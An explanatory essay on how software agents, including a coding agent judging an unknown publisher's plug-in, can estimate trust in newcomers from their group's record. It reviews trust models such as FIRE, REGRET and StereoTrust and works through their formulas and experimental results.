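# Accepting work from unknown agents on the reputation of their group

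## What it means to trust a stranger by its class

Class-level trust means judging an unknown source by the record of its group. People do this constantly. An employer takes a programmer more seriously because she comes from a company whose software works, and a patient accepts an injection from a nurse he has never met.

Software agents face the same problem in open systems. *FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) uses that term for networks where agents belong to different owners with different aims and can join or leave at any time. No agent knows all the others, and no central authority controls them.

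Suppose a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run software, must decide whether to install a plug-in that a publisher has offered it for part of its current job. Neither the agent nor anyone it can ask has used anything from this publisher, but the publisher is known to belong to a registry, a catalogue with a list of member publishers. Twenty of those members have a track record. Each has supplied 50 plug-ins, and 960 of the 1,000 were sound, meaning they did their job and did no harm.

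The agent here is the receiver (the "trustor" in the technical literature), the publisher is a newcomer, and the plug-in is an artifact. The registry's publishers form a source class, a set of sources that share an observable feature. The receiver can use the records of the twenty known members to build a class-level reputation, an estimate of how reliable members of the class are. The 96% figure describes only those twenty publishers, so the receiver needs more than that figure to judge the newcomer.

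### Trust as a probability

Most computational work on trust follows a definition that goes back to the sociologist Diego Gambetta. In the version that Huynh and colleagues adopt, trust is the subjective probability with which one agent judges that another will perform a particular action, before the first agent can monitor that action and in a context where it affects the first agent's own action. Because the probability is subjective, two receivers with different experience can assign different probabilities to the same publisher without either being mistaken. Once the plug-in has run for a month, the receiver can judge it by its results, and trust concerns only the next result. For the coding agent, trust in the newcomer is therefore the probability it assigns, before installation, to the plug-in being sound.

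Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* that a single number hides the beliefs that produced it. They agree with the economist Oliver Williamson that if trust were only subjective probability, the word would be redundant and theorists could drop it, but they deny that trust is only that. In their example, an anxious father wonders about the boy who walks his daughter home. He asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing rather than the probability of an assault, because any estimate needs a basis.

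They also separate competence from willingness, because the two call for different precautions. In the plug-in case, the forty bad plug-ins may all contain honest bugs, or they may all be attempts to steal passwords. The failure rate is 4% either way, but ordinary testing would catch many of the bugs and is less likely to catch the theft, because a thief writes code to pass the tests.

This seems right, and it is compatible with the definition. A receiver deciding whether to use the plug-in or write the code itself eventually needs a number. The number alone doesn't settle the decision, since Castelfranchi and Falcone treat trust as a matter of degree and reliance as a yes-or-no choice that also depends on how much risk the agent will bear. The reasons behind the number matter most when the receiver applies it to a new member. If the registry's staff review every submission, the newcomer's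 plug-in has passed the same review as the other thousand, and 96% is a fair first guess. If the twenty publishers instead do well because they are old firms with reputations to protect, the 96% has little bearing on a publisher that joined last week.

### Four grounds for accepting an artifact

A receiver can inspect the artifact, consult the observed results of the source's past artifacts (its individual record), or collect other agents' accounts of their dealings with the source (witness reports). It can also fall back on the class record.

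Unlike the other grounds for trust, inspection concerns the work itself rather than the agent offering it. An agent that could check every plug-in perfectly and effortlessly would not need trust. But reading code takes time, some faults appear only on inputs that nobody thought to try, and an agent that examines every line saves much less labour than it hoped to by accepting someone else's work.

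The natural next choice is the source's individual record. Liu, Datta and Rzadca (2011) point out in *Trust beyond reputation* that a receiver with enough direct experience of a source can predict its conduct reliably, but in large systems the receiver often has too little experience or none. It has none with a newcomer. Language-model agents raise a further worry. Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that such an agent's past results do not guarantee its future ones. In their example, an agent handling a travel request books flights that cover the whole conference the first time, but the next time it books a return on the morning of the last day because that ticket is on sale. They argue this without measuring it. If they are right, class records are weaker evidence too, because they consist of the same kind of past results.

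In FIRE, a trust model by Huynh and colleagues, the receiver looks for witness reports by querying its acquaintances. Those who have dealt with the source return their ratings, and the rest refer the receiver to others, until it has enough witnesses or the chain of referrals grows too long. This search can be too slow or find no witnesses, so FIRE also lets the receiver use references that the source itself presents, as a job applicant would. These are quick to get, but a rational source presents only its best ones, so the receiver should expect them to overstate the source's quality.

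What happens in FIRE when all of this is missing? The model has four components, for direct experience, witness reports, the source's own references and "role-based trust". Each yields a trust value T between −1 and +1 and a reliability ρ between 0 and 1, and the user assigns each an importance W. The combined score is a weighted mean:

T = Σ(W·ρ·T) / Σ(W·ρ)

For the three components that draw on ratings, reliability grows with the number of ratings up to a set threshold, and it is zero when there are no ratings. A component with zero reliability drops out of both sums, so a complete newcomer's combined score is its role-based score. FIRE also computes an overall reliability, Σ(W·ρ) / ΣW, which falls when components drop out. With four equally important components, it cannot exceed one quarter when only one has nonzero reliability.

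Role-based trust in FIRE closely resembles class-level trust, but the agent's owner writes the rules by hand and needs no observations to do so. One sample rule is that an ordinary seller delivers slightly less than the agreed quality (a value of −0.2, with a weight of 0.3), and another is that a government seller delivers what it agreed (a value of 0, with a weight of 0.9). If both apply to the same seller, the score is (0.3 × −0.2 + 0.9 × 0) / 1.2, or −0.05. A class record is less convenient because it requires observations, a thousand of them in the plug-in case, but it is based on how members of the class have actually behaved.

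### Cold start and the newcomer

Class records can also be missing. On the registry's opening day, no publisher has supplied anything, so there is nothing to average. Class-level trust does not help with this cold start of a whole system, and the receiver has to inspect the work, rely on hand-written rules or import a judgement from elsewhere. Class records address the narrower newcomer problem, in which the system holds plenty of records but one arrival has none. Writers on trust models sometimes call both problems "cold start", which makes the method sound more powerful than it is.

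The receiver may also be the newcomer. Liu and colleagues propose a dedicated network over which established agents tell inexperienced ones what they have learned about groups. Whether the newcomer is the receiver or the source affects how to read experiments. In the main test of FIRE, agents that used it gained about 40% more utility than agents that used SPORAS, a model that treats direct and second-hand ratings equally, and agents that chose at random did worst. Up to ten consumers left and up to ten joined in each round, while the 100 providers stayed the same. The result therefore concerns new receivers choosing among established sources, and it leaves open how well FIRE handles a source that nobody has met. All agents in the test also reported honestly.

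Language-model agents may be closer to a true cold start than the plug-in case suggests. In a table comparing older multi-agent research with current "agentic AI", Dignum and Dignum mark trust and reputation, which they describe as evaluating an agent's reliability over time, as absent from agentic AI. This is their judgement of the field, not a survey of deployed systems. If agents don't record how reliable other agents have been, there is no class record to consult.

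### Swift trust

The computational models took the idea from the study of human organisations. Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996), in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, asked how people work together in teams that form for one job and then dissolve. Members have to rely on each other from the first day, with no shared history and no time to build one. The answer was "swift trust", which members bring from outside the team by judging each other by role and category, as when an engineer trusts a colleague because that colleague is the accountant.

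Meyerson and colleagues predict that trust will form faster when people deal with each other in their roles rather than as individuals, and that it will suffer when roles blur or behaviour becomes inconsistent. They expect information about a person's category to matter more than evidence about the person, because it reduces uncertainty sooner. They also expect trust to form more quickly where the labour pool is small and the workers are more vulnerable. Finally, they observed that group members act as if trust were already in place, and that this can help bring about the behaviour they expect of each other.

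*Bootstrapping Trust Evaluations through Stereotypes* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2010) presents a model, inspired by theories of human organisational behaviour, in which agents generalise from known partners to unknown ones. The agents use stereotypes, which are rules that map observable features to an expected reliability.

One test of the human theory is *How to create trust quickly* (Kroeger, Racko and Burchell, 2020), which surveyed 172 project managers about the early stages of their last completed project. It measured trust in colleagues' ability, benevolence and integrity, and examined seven possible bases for that trust. Clear roles predicted all three kinds of trust, most strongly trust in ability (a standardised coefficient of 0.50). The expectation of working together again also predicted all three, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.43. Institutional categories, which the survey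 described as certificates and membership of professional associations, predicted none of the three after controlling for other factors.

This is awkward because a registry listing resembles a certificate or a membership. But the survey measured what went along with managers' trust in their colleagues, as the managers remembered it, and not whether the colleagues deserved it. A certificate could predict good work even if it had no effect on project managers' trust. A receiver that wants to judge a plug-in correctly needs to know how well the feature predicts conduct, which the survey did not test.

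Members of a temporary team trust each other partly because people who expect to meet again have a reason to behave well. A publisher has much less reason to do so if it can drop a name with a bad record and return under a new one (whitewashing). A receiver that uses the method of swift trust may therefore lack the conditions that made it safe.

### Chains of acquaintances

A more familiar way to deal with strangers is to rely on someone who knows them. If A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C to some extent. Many reputation systems work by finding such paths through a network.

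Liu and colleagues list the drawbacks of these chains. Building them takes a lot of computation and communication when there are many agents, and a single wrong referral corrupts the result. If each referral is right nine times in ten and the errors are independent, three in a row are all right only about 73% of the time. Trust in one context also need not extend to another. For example, A may trust B to serve good food without trusting B to recommend other people. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, note that people often assume trust is transitive, so that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C. They are concerned with security, particularly situations in which B can in effect add to A's own trust assumptions.

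A chain faces a more basic obstacle in the plug-in case, because it has to end with somebody who knows the newcomer, and the receiver can't reach anyone who does. Class-level trust doesn't need that last link. The receiver only needs to have dealt with other members of the registry, or to know someone who has. This evidence is weaker than the opinion about this publisher that a chain provides when it holds, because the class record is about other publishers and applies to this one only by generalisation.

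A receiver can use both. Liu and colleagues tested their model on data from Epinions, a site where users reviewed products and rated each other's reviews. They report that group membership alone gave an adequate first guess. When they used the available history to split each group into honest and dishonest members, the estimates became more accurate than those of standard trust models.

### Two assumptions

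The generalisation assumes that the newcomer really has the class feature and that the feature predicts conduct. In the version Liu and colleagues state, the receiver can determine an agent's profile, and the profile contains enough information to tell honest agents from dishonest ones.

Some features predict conduct for an obvious reason. Liu and colleagues imagine a computer in Tokyo that needs a partner to store a backup copy of its files. In its past interactions, machines in Beijing and Hong Kong have shared more of its online hours than machines in London and New York, so it picks one in Hong Kong without any record of that machine's history. The prediction is based on time zone, so it applies equally to a machine that joined yesterday. Registry membership has no such inherent link to sound code. If the registry admits anyone who fills in a form, the good record of its first twenty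 publishers may reflect who happened to sign up early. And if 96% of plug-ins from everywhere are sound, a 96% rate for the registry may be accurate even though membership doesn't make a plug-in any more likely to be sound.

The second assumption can fail even when the first holds. The registry's members may be excellent, but the party offering the plug-in may have copied a member's badge. In that case the 960 sound plug-ins are evidence only about the registry's real members.

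Liu and colleagues worry little about forgery. They argue that a third party usually maintains the profile, as a marketplace keeps a seller's transaction history, and that their model will probably discount features that are easy to fake, because such features do not separate good agents from bad. But a feature stops separating them only after the fakers' bad results have entered the record, and until then the receivers that rely on it get those bad results.

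## Choosing the class

The new publisher in the plug-in case belongs to other classes besides its registry. It may write password managers, work from Estonia, use an open licence and be less than a week old. Each feature is shared by a different set of known publishers with a different record, and the receiver has to decide which set to judge the new publisher by. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem.

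### Narrow and broad classes

A narrow class resembles the newcomer more closely, but a broad one has more records. Suppose the newcomer offers a password manager plug-in. Two of the registry's twenty known publishers have written ten password managers between them, and eight of those were sound. The receiver can start from the 80% rate for password managers or from the registry's overall rate of 96%.

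With only ten records, the 80% figure has a standard error of about 13 percentage points if the results are independent, compared with 0.6 points for the registry's rate. If password managers were as sound as everything else in the registry, a batch of ten would still contain two or more bad ones about 6% of the time. A receiver that sorted the thousand plug-ins into a hundred types of ten and looked for a worrying one should therefore expect to find about six that look this bad by luck. If it had seen 100 password managers and 20 had failed, luck would be a very unlikely explanation, and the narrow class would be the one to use.

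A class needs enough members as well as enough artifacts. Two publishers wrote all ten password managers, so the results are probably not independent either. If one publisher is careless, the 80% describes that publisher better than it describes password managers.

Liu and colleagues propose a test for whether a class has enough records, though they apply it only to stereotypes that an agent means to share with others. The agent picks a confidence level, such as 95%, and uses a statistical tool such as the Chernoff bound to find the minimum number of transactions. In a common form of that bound, the number is

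n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where δ is the chance of error that the agent tolerates and ε is the margin it allows. To be 95% sure of a success rate to within ten percentage points, the agent needs 185 transactions, and to within five points it needs 738. The registry's thousand records pass both tests and the ten password managers pass neither. The bound is cautious because it has to hold whatever the true rate is. A receiver that applied it to all its own decisions would end up using the broad class nearly every time.

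Relevance is harder to calculate, because it depends on why a class has its record. If the registry's 96% is the result of staff reviewing every submission, it should apply to password managers too. If thieves target password managers for the passwords they hold, the registry's rate is misleading for that class, however many records support it. A receiver that can identify a cause like this has some reason to prefer the narrow class on thin evidence, but merely noticing a low rate isn't enough.

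The features that define a class can describe the transaction as well as the source. Liu and colleagues suggest that a seller on an auction site may be careful with expensive goods and careless with cheap ones. In that case, the definition of the class should include the item's price.

### Classes fixed in advance

Some trust models do not have to choose classes because the environment or the agent's owner supplies them. In Sabater and Sierra's *REGRET*, every agent belongs to a group, and an agent that the receiver has never dealt with inherits the group's reputation by default. They reason that membership implies, before any other evidence, that the members share a way of thinking.

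The receiver rates its past dealings from −1 to +1. For each known member of the group it takes the mean of its own ratings, giving recent ones more weight, and then it averages across members:

R(group) = Σ ωᵢ · R(memberᵢ), with the weights ωᵢ adding up to 1

If the receiver knows nothing more, it gives every member the same weight. If it knows that some members behave more like the newcomer than others, it can give them more weight. This is an attractive compromise between a narrow class and a broad one, since the receiver can favour the most similar members without ignoring the rest. But the receiver must know which members are similar, and Sabater and Sierra don't say how it would find this out for a newcomer.

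REGRET gives each reputation a reliability, which has two parts. One part grows with the number of ratings, up to a level that the designer sets. It follows a sine curve, so half the required ratings give 71% of the maximum, whereas the corresponding measure in FIRE rises in a straight line and would give 50%. The other part falls when the ratings vary. But the reliability of a group's reputation is only the average of its members' reliabilities, so it doesn't reflect differences between members. Suppose half the members always earn +1 and the other half always earn −1. Each member is consistent, so a newcomer inherits a reputation of 0 with full reliability, although no member's own reputation is near 0.

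REGRET also keeps a separate reputation for each aspect of conduct. In one example, the score for being a good seller is 0.2 × delivery date + 0.2 × price + 0.6 × product quality. A newcomer can therefore inherit a good record for punctuality and a poor one for quality from the same group, and the receiver chooses how much weight to give each.

The full REGRET score combines four reputations. Two come from the receiver's own experience of the source and of the source's group, and two come from the experience that other members of the receiver's group have had of each. When the source is a newcomer, the two reputations about the source itself are empty. FIRE drops empty components automatically, but in REGRET the agent has to shift the weights. Sabater and Sierra present their experiments as demonstrations and say more experiments are needed to show how general the conclusions are. Their comparison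 with online marketplaces treats all agents as one group, so the results don't test inheritance between groups.

Liu and colleagues point out that REGRET assumes each agent belongs to a single institution and that other agents can tell which one. A newcomer then has only one class, so it cannot have classes with conflicting reputations. That assumption may suit employees of a firm, but not the publisher from Estonia, which belongs to one class as a publisher and another as an Estonian agent.

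FIRE allows several classes at once. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt explain in *Developing an Integrated Trust and Reputation Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* that the owner writes the rules because there is no general method for computing trust from a relationship between roles. Each rule can name both the receiver's role and the source's, so one seller can fall into different classes for different buyers. Besides the rules for ordinary and government sellers, they give one for a seller whose buyer is a friend. This rule sets the seller's expected performance at what it agreed to deliver (a value of 0, with a weight of 0.6).

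When several rules match, FIRE takes their weighted average, as with the ordinary government seller who scored −0.05. Huynh and colleagues suggest using the average weight of the matching rules as the score's reliability, which for that seller is (0.3 + 0.9) / 2, or 0.6. This formula doesn't account for disagreement between the rules. If one rule predicts the worst of a newcomer (−1) and another predicts the best (+1), each with a weight of 0.9, the score is 0 and its reliability is 0.9. The receiver then has high confidence in a neutral expectation, even though the two rules contradict each other.

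An owner who knows the field may still write better rules than a program could learn from a few dozen transactions. But the averaging does not correct a bad rule. If ordinary sellers turn out to deliver excellent goods, the −0.2 stays until the owner changes it.

### Grouping past partners

Liu and colleagues' StereoTrust model lets the receiver form classes from its own experience. It assumes that every agent has a profile listing features such as location, age or interests.

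The receiver starts by finding out which features are worth using. It labels each past partner honest or dishonest and measures how mixed the set is by its entropy:

H = −p_h log₂ p_h − p_d log₂ p_d

where p_h and p_d are the honest and dishonest shares. Entropy is 0 when all partners are alike and 1 when they split evenly. The receiver then sorts the partners by a feature, calculates the entropy within each resulting set, and averages these values in proportion to the size of the sets. The fall in entropy is the feature's information gain.

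For example, a receiver might have 20 past partners, 16 honest and 4 dishonest, which gives an entropy of 0.72. Ten of them sign their releases, and all ten are honest. Of the ten who don't sign, six are honest. The entropies of the two sets are 0 and 0.97, with an average of 0.49, so signing has an information gain of about 0.24. If the partners' choice of licence splits them into two sets of ten with eight honest members each, the licence has a gain of zero and the receiver can ignore it.

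Liu and colleagues let the receiver keep a fixed number of top-scoring features, or all those above a threshold. Neither rule prevents classes that are too narrow. A feature that differs for every partner, such as a name, puts each partner in a class of one. Each class then has zero entropy, so the name gets the highest possible score, 0.72, even though it is useless for judging anyone new. Information gain measures how well a feature separates the partners that the receiver already knows, and narrow classes always do that well. A designer has to leave such features out or require a minimum class size.

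The selected features define the groups. Groups can overlap, and the receiver can combine features to define a narrower group, such as publishers that sign their releases and write password managers. Membership can in principle be probabilistic, but the calculation uses only groups the newcomer certainly belongs to.

The receiver then adds up the good and bad results of all the members of each group and turns the totals into a trust value close to the group's success rate. Finally it takes a weighted sum over the newcomer's groups:

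T(newcomer) = Σ Wᵢ · T(groupᵢ)

The weight Wᵢ is the number of transactions with group i, divided by the total for all the newcomer's groups.

Weighting each class by its number of records favours the larger class when the two disagree. Suppose the receiver has also used 20 plug-ins from brand-new publishers outside the registry, and 12 of them were sound. The newcomer belongs to both the registry class, with a success rate of 96%, and the new-publisher class, with a rate of 60%. The weights are 1000/1020 and 20/1020, so the estimate is about 95.3%, and the poorer record of new publishers has lowered it by less than one percentage point.

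Liu and colleagues justify the weights by arguing that the more a receiver has dealt with a group, the more likely it is to meet that group's members again. That is a reasonable description of the receiver's habits, but how often it has dealt with a class doesn't show how well the class fits this newcomer. A receiver with good reason to distrust week-old publishers should base more than 2% of its estimate on that class.

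The receiver can do the sum in two ways. In the "sum of functions", it makes a probability distribution for each group and adds the distributions. In the "sum of parameters", it averages the groups' counts first and makes one distribution from the result. Suppose a newcomer belongs to two groups with 100 records each, one with a 90% success rate and the other with 50%. Both methods give an average of about 70%. The sum of functions has peaks near 90% and 50%, so the disagreement between the groups stays visible. The sum of parameters treats the newcomer as if it came from a single group with 70 successes and 30 failures, so its only peak is near 70%, a rate that neither group's record supports.

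StereoTrust also differs from REGRET in that it pools members' transactions, while REGRET with equal weights averages over members. Suppose one publisher in a registry has supplied 500 sound plug-ins and nineteen others have supplied one bad plug-in each. StereoTrust gives the group a success rate of 96%. REGRET scores the good publisher +1 and each of the others −1, so the group's reputation is −0.9. REGRET's score seems a better guide to what a new publisher will be like, because the newcomer is a separate publisher with no share in the large one's output. However, REGRET gives a member with one rating the same weight as a member with 500, so a few unlucky first attempts can ruin a group's reputation.

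### Splitting each group

StereoTrust gives a dishonest newcomer a high score when most members of its class are honest. Liu and colleagues therefore add a version called d-StereoTrust, in which the receiver divides each class into an honest subgroup, whose members have more successes than failures, and a dishonest subgroup containing the rest.

To place the newcomer between the two subgroups, the receiver asks other agents what share of their transactions with the newcomer succeeded. It asks members of the honest subgroup and agents that share the group's features but have never dealt with the receiver. It then compares the average answer with the average success rate it has seen in each subgroup, and weights each subgroup in inverse proportion to the difference.

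Suppose the honest subgroup averages 0.95, the dishonest one averages 0.30, and the witnesses report 0.80. The report is 0.15 from the honest average and 0.50 from the dishonest one. The honest subgroup gets a weight of 0.77 and the dishonest one 0.23. If the trust values equal the subgroup averages, the estimate is 0.77 × 0.95 + 0.23 × 0.30 = 0.80, the same as the witnesses' report.

The values match because weights in inverse proportion to distance always reproduce a value that lies between the two averages. Liu and colleagues say they use the witnesses' opinions only to measure closeness, not to calculate trust directly, but the distinction makes little difference unless the reports fall outside this range. A newcomer with perfect reports gets about 0.91 in the same example, because it can't score higher than the honest members that the receiver already knows.

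d-StereoTrust also needs witnesses, meaning other agents that have dealt with the source, and an agent that is new to everyone has none. Without their opinions, the method reduces to plain StereoTrust. The results for d-StereoTrust therefore apply to sources that are new to the receiver but known to another agent it can ask.

### Tests on Epinions and on synthetic data

Liu and colleagues collected data on 5,215 users, 224,500 reviews and 5,049,988 ratings from the review site Epinions. They picked 20 users at random as receivers and 150 as sources. The classes were product categories, and a user belonged to a category after writing or rating a review in it. Each receiver used the three categories with the highest information gain. A transaction was a receiver's rating of a source's review, and it was a success if the rating was "Very Helpful" or "Most Helpful". They took a source's true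 quality to be the average rating of its reviews, excluding reviews with fewer than 50 ratings.

They also generated data for a more hostile site with 200 agents, 40% of them dishonest. Honest agents gave good reviews or true feedback 90% of the time, and dishonest agents gave bad reviews or false feedback equally often. Both kinds wrote 70% of their reviews in four favourite categories, but the favourites differed. The table shows the mean absolute error of each method on a scale from 0 to 1, using the sum of functions where the method offers a choice. EigenTrust is a reputation system that weights each agent's opinion by that agent's own reputation.

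| Method | Needs reports about the source | Epinions | Synthetic, all sources | Synthetic, dishonest sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoTrust | No | 0.1006 | 0.1790 | 0.2588 |
| d-StereoTrust | Yes | 0.0512 | 0.1006 | 0.0968 |
| Honest/dishonest split without classes | Yes | 0.1245 | 0.1248 | 0.1205 |
| Average of reports from honest subgroups | Yes | 0.1286 | – | – |
| Average of reports from any witness | Yes | – | 0.1535 | 0.1642 |
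| EigenTrust | Yes | – | 0.1263 | 0.1002 |

The StereoTrust row is the relevant one for a true newcomer. On Epinions, its average error was about a tenth of the scale, lower than the error from averaging witness reports. This result is less impressive than it sounds because over 91% of all ratings on the site counted as successes, so most receivers had seen few bad reviews and had no basis for a negative stereotype. Liu and colleagues say that the basic model did not fit the true values well and overestimated trust. Giving every writer the site-wide average might have done almost as well, but they do not report that comparison.

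StereoTrust did worse on the hostile data. Its error was almost twice as large for dishonest sources (0.2588) as for honest ones (0.1307), and overall it was less accurate than averaging what witnesses said. Class membership alone helped least with dishonest sources, which are the ones a receiver mostly needs protection from.

d-StereoTrust, which adds witness reports, had the lowest error on both datasets. It beat the version that split partners into honest and dishonest without using classes, so the classes did contribute something. But the size of the gain on Epinions depends heavily on the aggregation method. With the sum of parameters, d-StereoTrust's error was 0.1105, slightly worse than basic StereoTrust. The comparison with EigenTrust comes only from the synthetic data.

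On Epinions, feature selection lowered the error of basic StereoTrust from 0.1114 to 0.1006. Nobody designed the link between categories and quality on that site, so even this small improvement is some evidence that a receiver can find useful classes in real records.

### Learning classes with a model tree

A receiver that groups sources by features must decide what to do when a source's groups imply different reliabilities. In their 2010 paper on stereotypes, Burnett, Norman and Sycara instead have the receiver fit a model tree, which maps a source's features directly to an expected reliability.

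The training data contain one example for each past partner, which records the partner's features and the receiver's trust in it from direct experience. The learning algorithm, M5, splits the examples on the feature that best separates trusted partners from distrusted ones, then keeps splitting the resulting parts in the same way. Each branch of the resulting model tree ends in a small regression formula that calculates a value from the features, whereas the branches of an ordinary decision tree end in fixed values.

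A receiver's tree might first split its partners by whether they sign their releases. It might then split those that don't by age and keep those that do in one group. To assess a newcomer, the receiver follows the branches that match the newcomer's features until it reaches one formula. The formula's output becomes the newcomer's base rate, the probability of a good result that the receiver assumes before it has any evidence about the newcomer itself.

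The tree puts every newcomer in exactly one class, so it doesn't have to average classes that disagree. If unsigned plug-ins are dangerous only when the publisher is new, a tree can represent that, but a weighted sum of separate groups for "unsigned" and "new" can't. The tree still requires a choice between narrow and broad classes, because each split leaves fewer examples on each side and the algorithm has to stop splitting at some point. Liu and colleagues add that explicit groups are easier for people to interpret, which is useful if an owner wants to know why an agent refused a plug-in.

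Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013) report in *Stereotypical trust and bias in dynamic multi-agent systems* that stereotypes can complement existing trust models and raise confidence in an evaluation when direct experience and witness reports are missing or scarce. They focus on highly dynamic systems, where a relationship may end before an agent has enough experience to judge its partner.

When a source leaves, the receiver has no more use for its individual record but can still apply what it learned about sources of that kind to the next arrival. Stereotypes should therefore help most where agents come and go quickly.

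Simulations can't establish how well learned classes work for real agents. Liu and colleagues gave honest and dishonest agents different favourite categories in their synthetic data, so their results show how accurately a receiver can judge sources when such a link exists, but not whether it exists outside the simulation. The number of kinds of source also matters, because it determines how much experience a receiver has of each. If a receiver's 100 experiences are spread evenly over five kinds, it has 20 of each, but if they are spread over 200 kinds, it has no experience of half of them. Real publishers, unlike simulated agents with fixed features, can also imitate the features of a trusted class.

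Şensoy, Yilmaz and Norman (2016), in *Stage*, look for classes that no single feature defines. They argue that malicious agents may share complex patterns in their descriptions or social networks. Their method searches these descriptions and networks for recurring patterns that may distinguish trustworthy agents from untrustworthy ones, then uses the patterns as features to train a regression model that estimates newcomers' reliability. In their tests, the method significantly outperformed well-known trust models when reliability was correlated with such patterns, and did at least as well as those models when it wasn't.

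The finding about uninformative features suggests that a receiver loses little by looking for classes that turn out not to exist. But it comes from tests, and a search for complex patterns considers far more possible classes than a search for single features. With few records, some patterns will fit by luck, as with the hundred types of plug-in. A receiver should check a pattern against partners left out of the search before refusing anyone because of it.

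### Borrowing stereotypes

All the learning methods need experience, and a receiver that has just joined has none. It can borrow stereotypes from agents that have been there longer.

The receiver then has to decide how far to believe each lender. Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2010) weight borrowed stereotypes according to the error of the lender's model, so a model that fits poorly counts for less. This gives the receiver a basis for judgment from its first day, but it doesn't protect the receiver from a lender that lies, since a good fit doesn't prove honesty. Liu and colleagues also object that Burnett, Norman and Sycara don't discuss how a receiver should choose its lenders.

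They propose a network in which agents share stereotypes and give more weight to lenders that have predicted outcomes correctly. Each agent keeps a list of lenders with a trust score between 0 and 1. It starts the list with agents it knows, or with random ones if it knows nobody, and asks those with the highest scores. Each lender's stereotype gets a weight equal to its score divided by the sum of the scores. After the transaction, the receiver checks which lenders predicted the outcome correctly and adjusts their scores.

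These scores for advice are separate from the scores for service, because an agent that writes good code may give bad advice about others. An honest lender can get a low score if its standards differ from the receiver's. This is the right result for the receiver, even if it looks unfair, because advice based on different standards is no use to the receiver.

Liu and colleagues tested the network on the synthetic data with ten receivers that had fewer than five past interactions each. The average error was 0.1242, about 13% lower than when the same receivers borrowed from random lenders. Basic StereoTrust had a much higher average error, 0.1790, even though its receivers had enough experience of their own to rely on. The difference was larger for dishonest sources, 0.1211 against 0.2588.

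A likely explanation is that it takes several agents' histories to supply enough bad sources for an accurate negative stereotype. If that's right, experienced agents should borrow too. The evidence comes from one synthetic dataset design and ten receivers, so the experiment is worth repeating before anyone relies on the result.

Lenders can also be prejudiced. Burnett and colleagues (2013) call the opinions that agents pass on about kinds of source "stereotypical reputation", and report that stereotyping can help a receiver detect unwanted biases in the opinions it hears. For example, a lender may be accurate about most publishers but consistently too harsh on Estonian ones. An overall score for the lender would slightly discount all its advice. A receiver that notices which features go with the errors can ignore the lender's advice on Estonian publishers and use the rest.

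The receiver can also judge witnesses by their class. *Bootstrapping Trust with Partial and Subjective Observability* (Taylor, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) describes STAGE, which discounts witness reports and bases the discount on stereotypes about witnesses when a witness has no record of its own.

Another problem arises when the receiver and lender are both honest but see different things. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, two taxi customers disagree about what counts as suitable storage for a suitcase. If one tells the other that taxis with suitable storage are reliable, the advice may mean nothing to the listener. The same could happen with "well-documented" or "actively maintained" plug-ins. The problem is worst when the lender can't inspect the newcomer directly and has to rely on the receiver's description.

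The POSSTR model learns to translate the receiver's descriptions of sources into the lender's terms. The receiver and the lender first find sources that both have observed and pair their descriptions as training data. For each feature that the lender uses, a simple statistical classifier (naive Bayes) learns to predict from the receiver's description whether the lender would see that feature. When a newcomer arrives, the classifiers translate the receiver's description, and the lender's own model tree uses the result to produce an estimate. The receiver takes the unweighted average of its own estimate and those of its lenders.

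Taylor and colleagues tested this in a simulated marketplace with 20 receivers and 100 sources. They ran the simulation 50 times, for 250 rounds each. In each round a receiver chose among ten random sources and could consult ten random witnesses. Every agent had a 5% chance of leaving after each round, so agents stayed about 20 rounds on average, too short for a receiver to deal with most of the sources.

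Translation made no difference when lenders could observe every source themselves. When lenders could only recall features they had noted in their own earlier assessments, receivers without translation earned less, and those with POSSTR did better. In the hardest condition, the receiver concealed who the source was, so lenders had only a description of it. Receivers without translation then earned much less than before, while POSSTR's results hardly changed.

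The hardest condition, in which no lender has met the publisher, resembles the plug-in case. Translation still works there because it depends on other sources that the receiver and its lenders have all looked at, even if they haven't dealt with them. A receiver that has just joined could therefore prepare by browsing the registry and comparing descriptions with its lenders before it installs anything. But it can't translate a feature that didn't appear in any of the sources they both looked at, and a new kind of publisher is likely to have some features like that.

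## Checking that the newcomer belongs to the class

Most trust models take the newcomer's features as given. *Using Tags To Bootstrap Stereotypes And Trust* (Player and Griffiths, 2017) states this assumption explicitly, describing an agent's features in its model as "fully and accurately observable". A real receiver has less information. In the plug-in case, it has a message from a publisher that claims to belong to the registry, and the registry's record is relevant only if that claim is true.

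### How impostors change the estimate

Suppose 90% of the publishers that claim to belong to the registry really do. The members' plug-ins are sound 96% of the time and the impostors' only 20% of the time. The expected figure for a claimant is

0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.884

The failure rate has risen from 4% to 11.6%, and impostors cause more than two thirds of the failures. Choosing a better class would not help much, since even perfect members would only lower the failure rate to 8%. Collecting more records about members would not help at all.

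Even an imperfect membership check helps a great deal. If it stops nine impostors in ten and turns away one real member in twenty, about 98.8% of the claimants that pass are real members, and the expected figure rises to 95.1%.

The receiver rarely knows the share of impostors, and the share can change. It depends on how much effort or money an impostor needs to pass as a member, and how much the impostor gains by it. Once receivers start accepting plug-ins because they carry a certain badge, many impostors may copy it, even if nobody bothered to last year.

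### Signs and hidden qualities

In *From Manifesta to Krypta*, Falcone, Piunti and colleagues (2011) distinguish the signs an agent can read (manifesta) from the internal features that govern how another agent behaves and how well it does a task (krypta). Their simulations are set in a medical domain. When the simulated agents delegate tasks to partners they may not know, they reason from signs to categories, which cover both competence and disposition. Falcone and colleagues conclude that the ability to reason this way matters in open systems.

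For example, a patient who sees a white coat infers that the wearer is a doctor, and then that the wearer knows the right dose. Doctors' track record supports only the second inference.

Player and Griffiths call observable features "tags" and use them for a receiver that has too little experience to learn stereotypes. The receiver compares the source's tags with its own. At the start it expects a source with similar tags to behave as the receiver itself would. After each dealing it adjusts the expectation attached to each tag, and it keeps a running average of how wrong that tag's predictions have been. The base rate for a newcomer is the average over all tags of

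expectation × (1 − average error)

If two tags both predict 0.9, but one has an average error of 0 and the other 0.5, the base rate is (0.9 + 0.45) / 2, or 0.675. An unreliable tag therefore lowers trust, when arguably it should be left out of the calculation.

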